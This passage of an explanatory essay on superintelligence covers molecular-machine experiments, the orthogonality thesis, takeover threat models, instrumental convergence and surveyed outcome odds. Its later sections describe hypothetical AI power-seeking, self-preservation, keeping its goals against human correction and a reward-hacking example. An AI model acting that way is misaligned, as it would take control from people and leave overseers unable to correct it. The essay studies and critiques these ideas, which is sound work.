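| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Put a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Put a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
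| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The first two rows bear on the argument between Drexler and Smalley. On bare silicon, pushing the molecules together gave the wrong reaction nearly half the time, much as Smalley would have expected. Preparing the site, the sort of change in conditions that Drexler said would solve the problem, raised the success rate to 93 per cent. Neither experiment used fingers, enzymes or water. The list of reliable reactions is still short but growing. To remove silicon reliably, Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs.

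These rates are far too low for manufacturing. The four operations that produce two four-atom chains side by side on the prepared surface have about a 70 per cent chance of all succeeding. At 93 per cent per step, a structure that took 100 steps would come out right about once in a thousand attempts. One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time with an even chance of no mistakes would require a failure rate below one in 2,500 steps. A factory could also correct its mistakes, as Blue and colleagues did when they removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step.

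The carbon experiments were also done in conditions far from those of a factory, in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool delivers one pair of atoms and is then used up, and chemists make the tools in advance by ordinary methods. A nanofactory would have to reload its own tools. It would also need a vast number of them working at once, since a single microscope placing one pair of atoms a second would take about 800 trillion years to deposit a gram of carbon.

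### Titotal's sceptical review

Titotal reviewed the history of this research in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay on machines made of diamond-like materials. In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started a project to build a nanofactory by 2030. Nearly everyone on the project worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool for placing carbon pairs on diamond. At this scale, a tool has to bond to whatever it carries, which makes letting go difficult. Titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand and to the wall, then ripping your hand away. In the simulations, the germanium version of the tool failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The tools could also stick to one another.

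The only experimental team in the project, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, so the team couldn't have seen whether a placement had worked. It moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. Titotal concluded that if Drexler-style factories are possible, they probably won't use diamond, and guessed that at the current rate of research they were at least 60 years away.

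The 2026 results weaken part of this case. Titotal wrote that the project had never managed to put a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and that is still true. But Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* points out that Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of the new papers, so they have now helped to do something similar on silicon. Titotal had allowed that a new technique might revive the field. Freitas and Merkle's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) called several of the known problems "research challenges, not showstoppers". That has turned out to be right for the problem of getting a tool to let go of carbon.

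Several readers of titotal's essay objected that it was about the pace of human research and so had little to do with a superintelligence. They have a point, since titotal set aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion and looked only about a decade ahead. But titotal also had a fair reply, that physical difficulties are the right evidence. A smarter physicist still couldn't have seen the atoms on the diamond, though she might have switched to silicon sooner.

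Other readers argued that diamond machines were only an example, and that engineered cells could do much of the same work. This supports the general claim that a superintelligence would find some powerful technology. But as one commenter replied, people should be at least a little less confident when their favourite example turns out to have problems.

### How many rounds of testing?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that early superintelligences might not be able to build every technology that is physically possible. Their best guess is that an early superintelligence could build molecular machines, because the problem seems to require mostly thinking and they don't expect the testing to take long. They say their wider argument doesn't depend on this.

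The carbon experiments suggest how far calculation could go without experiment. When the tool pulls away, either its bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's bond to the chip does. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strength of the first bond as 5.20 electronvolts (a unit of energy) and the second as 5.14. On those figures the tool should, if anything, have taken the carbon back, but in the laboratory the carbon nearly always stayed on the chip. A simulation of the whole movement did reproduce the result, so better calculation helps. But present approximations in quantum chemistry can't reliably settle a difference of about 1 per cent, and a machine with thousands of different steps would probably involve many differences that small.

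Nobody knows how many stages and rounds of testing it would take to get from proteins to stiff machines, or how long each round would last. Suppose there are ten stages, each of which needs tools from the stage before. If every stage takes 20 rounds and each round takes a week, the whole route takes nearly four years. If a superintelligence needs only three rounds per stage, it takes seven months. But if each round takes two months because someone has to build a new instrument, even three rounds per stage take five years.

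Reliability is especially slow to test at the beginning. The 163 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below about 2 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million operations without a failure. At one operation an hour, that would take more than 300 years. At Drexler's million operations a second, it would take three seconds, but only after someone has built machines that fast.

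People have made slow progress on molecular machines so far. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the chemist Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The company became CBN Nano Technologies after a takeover in 2017. It reported pulling a chosen hydrogen atom off a chip in December 2025, and did not report placing carbon until May 2026. Those 18 years are weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could start from the company's published results and might have far more money and equipment. But they suggest that much of the work is building instruments and preparing surfaces, which a machine can't do just by thinking.

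### The three versions of the claim

The in-principle version of the claim is certainly true of protein machines, because they exist. It is probably true of stiff machines too, because no known law forbids them and some of the necessary steps now work on silicon. But nobody has shown that a machine can reload its tools, run at room temperature and copy itself, and one impossible step could rule out a particular design.

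The eventual version looks strong if it means that a superintelligence would build molecular machines far more capable than those in cells. It could try a huge number of materials and designs, and only one of them has to work. The case for Drexler's diamond factory is much weaker, because a superintelligence might find that diamond is too difficult to work with to be worth using, and never build one.

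New protein machines seem quite likely within a few years, because AI already designs proteins and laboratories can already make them. A factory of stiff machines is possible in that time, but the case for it rests mainly on Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that testing would be short. The carbon experiments make the technology more believable but do little to support that guess. A tool that reloaded itself and worked at room temperature would be stronger evidence, especially if its designers had needed only a few attempts to get it right.

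## Why greater capability widens the range of outcomes

A factory of molecular machines could make medicines or weapons, depending on what its owner wanted. Great capability in general can also be used for good or harm, which is an argument that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly.

1. A more capable agent can bring about more states of the world.
2. Which of them it brings about depends on its aims.
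3. Aims and intelligence can vary independently.
4. So as capability grows, the best outcome within reach gets better, the worst gets worse, and intelligence alone doesn't ensure the good one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power in a way that makes the first step precise. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for them. Let *A* be everything a weaker agent could bring about and *B* everything a stronger one could. If *B* includes all of *A*, then however anyone scores the outcomes,

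best(*B*) ≥ best(*A*) and worst(*B*) ≤ worst(*A*).

The table uses disease as an example.

| Who acts | Best reachable outcome | Worst reachable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A medieval physician | Some patients recover sooner | Some patients die of the treatment |
| Today's governments and laboratories | A disease disappears, as smallpox did | An artificial epidemic kills millions |
| A superintelligence near technological maturity | Nobody falls ill or ages | Nobody survives |

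These are the outcomes each could bring about, which may be very different from the likely ones. Suppose an outcome's value to people is *c* × *a*, where *c* is the capability of whoever steers and *a* runs from −1, for aims completely opposed to people's interests, to 1, for aims that match them. Then

spread of outcomes = *c* × spread of *a*.

In this model, the spread of outcomes would be zero if everyone knew a superintelligence's aims exactly, however capable it was. But if an AI's capability grows tenfold while developers halve their uncertainty about its aims, the spread still grows fivefold.

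The first step has exceptions, because greater ability can remove options. For example, a partner may refuse a deal with someone clever enough to cheat. But a superintelligence could usually do whatever a weaker agent could, so the step holds well enough for the argument.

The argument that greater capability widens the range of outcomes doesn't show which end of the range is more likely. According to Betz's (2017) reconstruction in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Bostrom draws the stronger conclusion that catastrophe is a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion.

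### Can any aim go with any intelligence?

The third step is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. He imagines a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that a highly intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

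AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined, plans the same way whatever its reward measures, so it would be as good at infecting patients as at curing them. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that physically possible superintelligent agents could also have almost any goal.

Many people doubt that a superintelligence would keep pursuing a pointless goal such as counting grains of sand. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped that the capacity to reason might lead to moral insight. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon similarly suggested that a superintelligence, which is supposed to exceed people in virtually every domain, should also be better at reflecting on whether its goals are worth having. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström agrees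 that a system unable to do this wouldn't fit the definition of superintelligence.

An agent can reflect on a goal and keep it. A historian can understand exactly why Viking raiders valued plunder without wanting to plunder anyone. An agent also judges any change to its goals by its current goals, so one that wants to count grains of sand would have reason to avoid coming to love poetry, because it would then count less sand. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be unable to grasp them and still plan extremely well. Such a machine might not count as superintelligent if the definition requires surpassing humans in ethics, but it would be just as dangerous.

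A superintelligence's moral insight might not reassure people. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if objective values exist and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow them whether or not its designers want it to. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) predicts that a superintelligence's ethics will diverge from ours and perhaps become incomprehensible to us. It might conclude, for instance, that the interests of insects far outweigh those of people. If all intelligent minds agreed about ethics, their aims would vary less, but those aims would not necessarily be good for us.

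A better objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not what is likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel compares it to the laws of thermodynamics, which allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) points out that people will build and teach the first such minds, so their aims won't be drawn at random from all possible aims. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says the thesis doesn't apply to language models at all, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge.

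Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that he suggested this plan to the language model GPT-4o as an informal test, and that it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He contrasts such models with simple systems that exploit badly chosen rewards, such as one that had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

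Thorstad's test is good evidence that language models understand what people value, so crude misunderstandings of the kind Russell imagined now seem less likely. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in a long task that gave it real power, since a dishonest person could give the same answer. Human values also vary a lot. Some people who absorbed the values of their societies founded hospitals and others ran death camps, so an AI whose aims fell within the human range could still produce very different outcomes.

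### Could an AI take control?

An AI's aims affect the world only as far as it can act on them. Bostrom's 2014 book, summarised in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, planning for distant goals, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so being better than the best human hacker would not be enough. But an AI might need only one superpower at first, because a system that was excellent at AI research could use that ability to develop the others.

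The evidence for these powers is uneven. AI is already good at finding software flaws, but the effects of its persuasion mostly fade, and the need for experiments and factories often delays new technology.

An agent with enough of these powers might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, 2016). Whether a technology is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

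Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. On their book's website, *We'd Lose* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with one "a dicey affair". Their case relies on a large gap in speed and skill, and on technologies the defenders haven't thought of. The machine wouldn't need its own army or factories at the start, because people do many things for anyone who pays or persuades them.

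A popular historical comparison is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which readers debated in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). In each case, a few hundred Spaniards overcame an empire of millions. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have human allies too, and might emerge from a war between human factions as the dominant power. His answer is fair, but it makes the outcome depend on divisions among people as well as on intelligence.

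The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Brains grew enormously during the evolution leading up to humans, but no animal gained control of the planet as a result. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relationship to people with people's relationship to mice. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

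Power also takes resources, as a simple calculation shows. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed a suggestion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it an output of

$1 billion × 10,000 = $10 trillion,

which is less than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that even this gain would leave the team with a modest share of the total, and that governments would probably seize a dominant firm's assets by force before it could take over. He thought a sudden, unexpected jump in capability was the main way round this. The sums look different for a developer that already spends $100 billion a year, which would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output. Another reader pointed out that an AI might not need most of the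 economy if it could outmatch the world's armed forces.

### Rivals, deterrence and human control

A superintelligence might also have rivals. One argument for this is that if AI develops continuously, as industry did during the Industrial Revolution, several projects will be only slightly behind the leader and can form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo (2019) describes and disputes this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his key objections had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

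The disagreement partly depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, a one-year lead equals 10 to 100 years of progress at that era's pace. An army with that lead would usually win. But if progress and copying both speed up tenfold, a one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks, and the gap in technology is no larger than before. A lead is most dangerous when progress speeds up but copying doesn't, for instance because the leader keeps its best systems secret.

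Nuclear weapons are another check. Rodriguez's summary of a podcast discussion argues that using AI to disarm a nuclear rival would be a huge gamble, because even a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 1,000 warheads would leave 50. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real target, so it could never be confident of success. Deterrence works on leaders who care about their cities. It might also restrain an AI that needed data centres and power stations, but not one that had nothing to lose from retaliation.

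People may also keep control of AI deliberately, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo now works on ways to delay superintelligence. "AI 2040", which he co-wrote, proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to avoid a race. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested in 2007 that AIs could watch other AIs, because people would be too slow. In his proposal, a large community of people and AIs would live under a constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. This would work only if the AIs' aims differed enough that they didn't all want to break the same rule.

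These checks are good reasons to doubt that the first superintelligence would automatically win, but they are much less reassuring if a superintelligence arrived suddenly or already ran much of the economy. They also do more to prevent domination than destruction. The EA Forum's entry notes that domination may be much harder to achieve, because a ruler has to survive every later challenge. An agent could therefore be able to cause a catastrophe long before it could run the world well.

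### Who steers

If one AI gained a decisive strategic advantage, the future would depend mostly on that AI's aims. Bostrom calls an agent with no significant rivals a *singleton*. This case has the widest spread of outcomes, because nobody could veto the AI's plans and its aims might lie far outside the human range. A singleton might not need to be far more intelligent than we are. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that present human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, given patience, good coordination and no opponents.

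A small group that controlled an obedient superintelligence would have human aims, so it would not use the AI to count sand for ever. It would probably want at least some people to survive, so extinction would be less likely than with an AI of unknown aims, but lasting tyranny might be more likely. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and obedient machines could replace all of them. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace argued that the United States might have used its early monopoly on the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but that a small group of Americans could hardly have done so alone.

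Competition among many actors has two opposite effects. If *n* equally powerful actors have independent aims, and the result is a compromise halfway between them all, the spread in the earlier model shrinks to

*c* × (spread of *a*) / √*n*.

With 100 actors it is a tenth as wide as with one, so both paradise and disaster become less likely. But some outcomes aren't compromises. If each of the 100 actors has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

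1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Having many actors narrows the range of outcomes if they can restrain one another, but adds to the danger if any one of them can destroy everything. Better defences would reduce that danger by making a single actor less likely to succeed.

It is also possible that nobody will control the outcome. Every fishing crew may want fish to remain in the sea, yet each has a reason to catch them before the others do, and better boats empty the sea sooner. Competing companies or governments could similarly hand more decisions to AI because anyone who held back would lose. Goertzel suggests that in a struggle between superintelligences, the winners might be those that cared only that their successors were powerful, not what they wanted. Competition, rather than anyone's choice, would then determine the aims that shaped the future. Greater capability would still make wonderful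 outcomes possible, but there would be less reason to expect anyone to bring them about.

### Do most aims lead to the same place?

Greater capability might instead narrow the range of outcomes. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, because these help with almost any goal. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine that wanted just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to check again and again that it had really made 32, if doing so didn't harm anything it cared about.

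If the thesis is right, a machine that aimed to make paperclips and one that aimed to calculate the digits of pi would fill space with different things, but both might use up the matter and energy that people need. In that case, the range of possible universes would still be wide, but the range of outcomes for people would narrow towards the bad ones.

Some researchers have tried to prove a version of this. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its preferences are random, it likes the shutdown outcome best only one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind in 2021. Thorstad replies that the counting depends on how one divides up the options. If shutting down led instead to a "Dreamland" of 90 harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, an agent with random preferences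 would favour Dreamland 90 times out of 99, but nobody would conclude from this that most AIs want to count sheep.

Thorstad also separates three claims that are easy to confuse: power may be useful for many goals, agents may seek some power, and agents may seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would lack such scruples. Goertzel objects that Bostrom never says whether his "wide range" of goals means 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent.

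The thesis is strong when one position lets an agent do everything another does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals would be more likely than not to choose the position with more options. The thesis is weaker when a choice closes off some options while opening others, as real choices usually do, because what the agent chooses can then depend on its goals.

| Power | Agent that dislikes only one outcome | Agent that likes only one outcome |
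|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, with the other nine equally likely | 100% chance of satisfaction | 11% |
| Raise one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely | 92% | 25% |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first power, while the one that is hard to please prefers the second. Nobody can say which power an AI would seek without knowing something about its goals.

Near-absolute power is different, because it lets an agent get almost anything it might want. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had severe drawbacks. The thesis has much less predictive value in a world where many strong rivals make grabbing power risky. Bostrom likewise warns that rivals of similar power complicate his examples. Convergence towards a bad outcome is therefore most likely when a single AI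 could gain a decisive strategic advantage, unless its designers have given it aims that hold it back. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be plenty to worry about, though he doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals.

### Correcting mistakes and making deals

A more hopeful reason to expect a narrower range is that a capable agent makes fewer mistakes and can notice and repair many of those it does make. Many of history's disasters, such as famines that followed foolish farming policies, were outcomes hardly anyone wanted. A superintelligence that shared people's aims could prevent many such disasters.

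Greater capability only removes outcomes that are bad by the agent's own standards. If its aims were wrong, its skill would make the result worse, and it would have a reason to stop people from correcting those aims because it would want to keep them. People also couldn't correct some mistakes because nobody would survive them.

Capable agents might bargain instead of fighting. Suppose two equal sides want the same resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original total from a war, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than that. People often fail to make such deals because they can't trust the other side. Bostrom suggests that AIs could solve this problem by changing their own goals so that they wanted to keep their promises, and letting others verify the change.

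A deal reflects what each side could get without it. If people had a 1 per cent chance of winning that war, they could expect only 0.8 per cent of the resources from fighting, and might have to accept a deal worth little more. That could still be a good result if the resources were large enough. For example, 0.8 per cent of the Sun's output is roughly a trillion times the electricity the world now generates. But if people had no chance of winning and no way to make a war damaging to a superintelligence that didn't care about them, it would have no reason to offer them anything.

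## The outcomes described, and the odds people give them

Writers on superintelligence have described many possible futures, ranging from a world with no serious problems left to one full of suffering. Most explain how the future they describe could come about, but few say how likely it is. Most of the available probabilities come from surveys, forecasters and a few outspoken researchers.

### Good futures, and good futures that fall short

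In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do all day in a "solved world", where they have reached technological maturity and learned to govern themselves well. Losing paid work is the smaller problem, since people without jobs could still exercise, study or bring up children. The larger problem is that machines could remove the reasons for doing those things too. A pill might keep someone as fit as running does, and a robot might look after a child better than a parent can. Bostrom answers that people would still have pleasure, beauty, activities worth doing for their own sake, and goals they set themselves, as players do in a game. Other people's wishes would also supply some goals that a machine couldn't meet, such as a friend's wish for a song that you wrote yourself.

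Bostrom doesn't predict this world. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a future could be just as comfortable and still miss most of the value it could have had. Prosperous societies, including slave-owning ones, have often done terrible things without seeing them as wrong. A rich and peaceful future might depend on billions of digital minds and treat them as tools, even though they can suffer.

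MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think the value of the future may behave like a product of many factors, so that one low factor drags down the whole. If five factors each reach half their best level, the result is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

of the best possible future, although no single factor looks like a disaster. MacAskill also gives an example of what this means for priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of the best possible value. The expected value is then 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much.

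The argument depends on the best future being far better than a comfortable one. Someone who thinks that ten billion free and happy people have most of what matters might value the comfortable future at 90 per cent of the best one instead of 10. Making survival certain would then add 18 points, while perfecting the future would add only 8.

### If AI changes little

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known case for a small effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each by about 14.4 per cent on average. The total gain in productivity over the decade would be

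0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Acemoglu based these figures on the AI of 2023, which could do far less than today's. His estimate is now a poor guide to what AI can do, but AI could still have only a small effect if companies are slow to use it or governments stop its development. In this future, people keep their present problems, including ageing and disease, and their control over what happens next.

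### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. A state that raised nearly all its revenue from automated industry would resemble one funded by oil, and many oil states have paid little attention to their citizens.

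Each step could be voluntary, because any company or country that held back would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less political influence and so find it harder to win laws that protect their economic power.

People would start with large advantages, since they own the companies and elect the governments. Obedient AI advisers could also warn them of what was happening. But ownership only lasts as long as the state enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that sort of protection to weaken. The result could range from a comfortable retirement for humanity to a slow loss of the land and energy that people need to live.

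### Rule by a few that never ends

Obedient machines could replace a ruler's soldiers and officials, and they could also make the regime last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve an institution's values for millions of years or longer. Past tyrannies have changed because rulers died and their successors wanted something different. An AI can't die of old age, and its owners can store many copies and compare them to detect changes, much as computers already correct errors in stored data. New AIs could consult the original whenever it was unclear what the founders would have wanted.

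Such a regime might still fall to an outside rival. Its stability would be an advantage if it preserved good values, for example through a ban on slavery. But nobody could correct its founders' mistakes unless the founders had allowed for that.

### Extinction, and worse

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that extinction is the almost certain result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they wish, without understanding what the numbers do. Training rewards good behaviour but doesn't determine what the AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. They think a superintelligence would have equally strange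 tastes and the power to satisfy them. Its factories and waste heat would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, even if it didn't hate anyone.

This argument is especially open to the objection that an AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them the Earth, since the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would care about people in a way that helped them. A slight interest in people could lead it to keep only a few of them, or to replace them with something it liked better.

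Some futures could be worse than extinction. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor describe how suffering could spread on a vast scale. An AI might run huge numbers of simulated minds for research without caring how they felt, or threaten to torture minds to win a conflict. A superintelligence could also prevent suffering on the same scale, for instance among wild animals. The scale of these risks depends on whether computer programs can feel anything, which nobody knows. If they can't, only people and animals could be victims, and there would be far fewer of them.

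### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Many are hard to place on a scale from good to bad.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and superintelligences live side by side under property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property and share what machines produce |
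| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| Protector god | A hidden AI helps people while letting them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of people |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who regard them proudly as their children |
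| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, much as a zoo keeps animals |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence |
| Reversion | People return to a simpler society without advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out before they build a superintelligence |

People die out in only three of the twelve outcomes, and in one of those, Descendants, they do so contentedly. No superintelligence exists in Egalitarian utopia, 1984, Reversion or Self-destruction. Several outcomes differ mainly in who is in charge. Someone who values comfort might prefer the benevolent dictator to the egalitarian utopia, while almost any other outcome might appeal more than the dictator to someone who values self-government. Two people could therefore agree about which future was coming and still disagree about whether it was good.

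### What AI researchers expect

The best evidence of how AI researchers see the whole range of outcomes comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*, a guide to its methods.

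Participants had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good, such as people's lives rapidly getting much better, to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The three in between were good overall, roughly neutral and bad overall.

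The median participant gave extremely good outcomes a 10 per cent chance and extremely bad ones 5 per cent. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9 per cent. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68 per cent of participants, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Some probability was given to both extremes by 64 per cent of participants.

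The median probability given to extremely good outcomes fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues also cite a separate 2019 survey, in which the median answers from 524 researchers were 20, 27, 16, 10 and 2 per cent, in order from extremely good to extremely bad. These add up to only 75 per cent because each outcome's median was calculated separately.

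### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts also asked each participant one question, chosen at random from three, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table compares the answers with those to the broader question.

| What participants estimated | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 5% | 38% |
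| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row describes only one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The mean answer to the second row's question was 16.2 per cent, well above the 9 per cent for extremely bad outcomes in general. The 9 per cent may be lower because people had to divide 100 per cent among five boxes, which left less for each.

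Wording affected the dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116, although an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks. In another study that Grace and colleagues describe, the public's estimates of the risk AI poses to human existence differed by a factor of nearly a million. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

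AI Impacts doubts that its participants wrote 5 per cent when they meant something like one in a million, because they would have been more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent. Those who had thought most about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers, which wouldn't happen if people usually came to see such numbers as absurd after thinking about them. These are good reasons to believe that 5 per cent doesn't mean almost zero, but they don't make the figure precise, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

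The category is also vague. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says headlines reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, and some participants mentioned other disasters when they could answer in their own words. The survey also had no separate category for suffering worse than extinction.

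### Who answered

Only 15 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation to the survey reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) took part. A reader commenting on the paper suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. At the extreme, everyone who didn't take part would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at zero. The median for everyone invited would then also be zero, but roughly one in twelve would still have put the chance at 5 per cent or more.

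Several facts make it unlikely that the survey's results were badly skewed by who chose to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to give higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall estimate.

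A different audience can give very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, answering a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. They had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for two more years since that survey.

Researchers' views may also have changed over those two years. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026), described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison only suggests that support for slowing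 down has grown.

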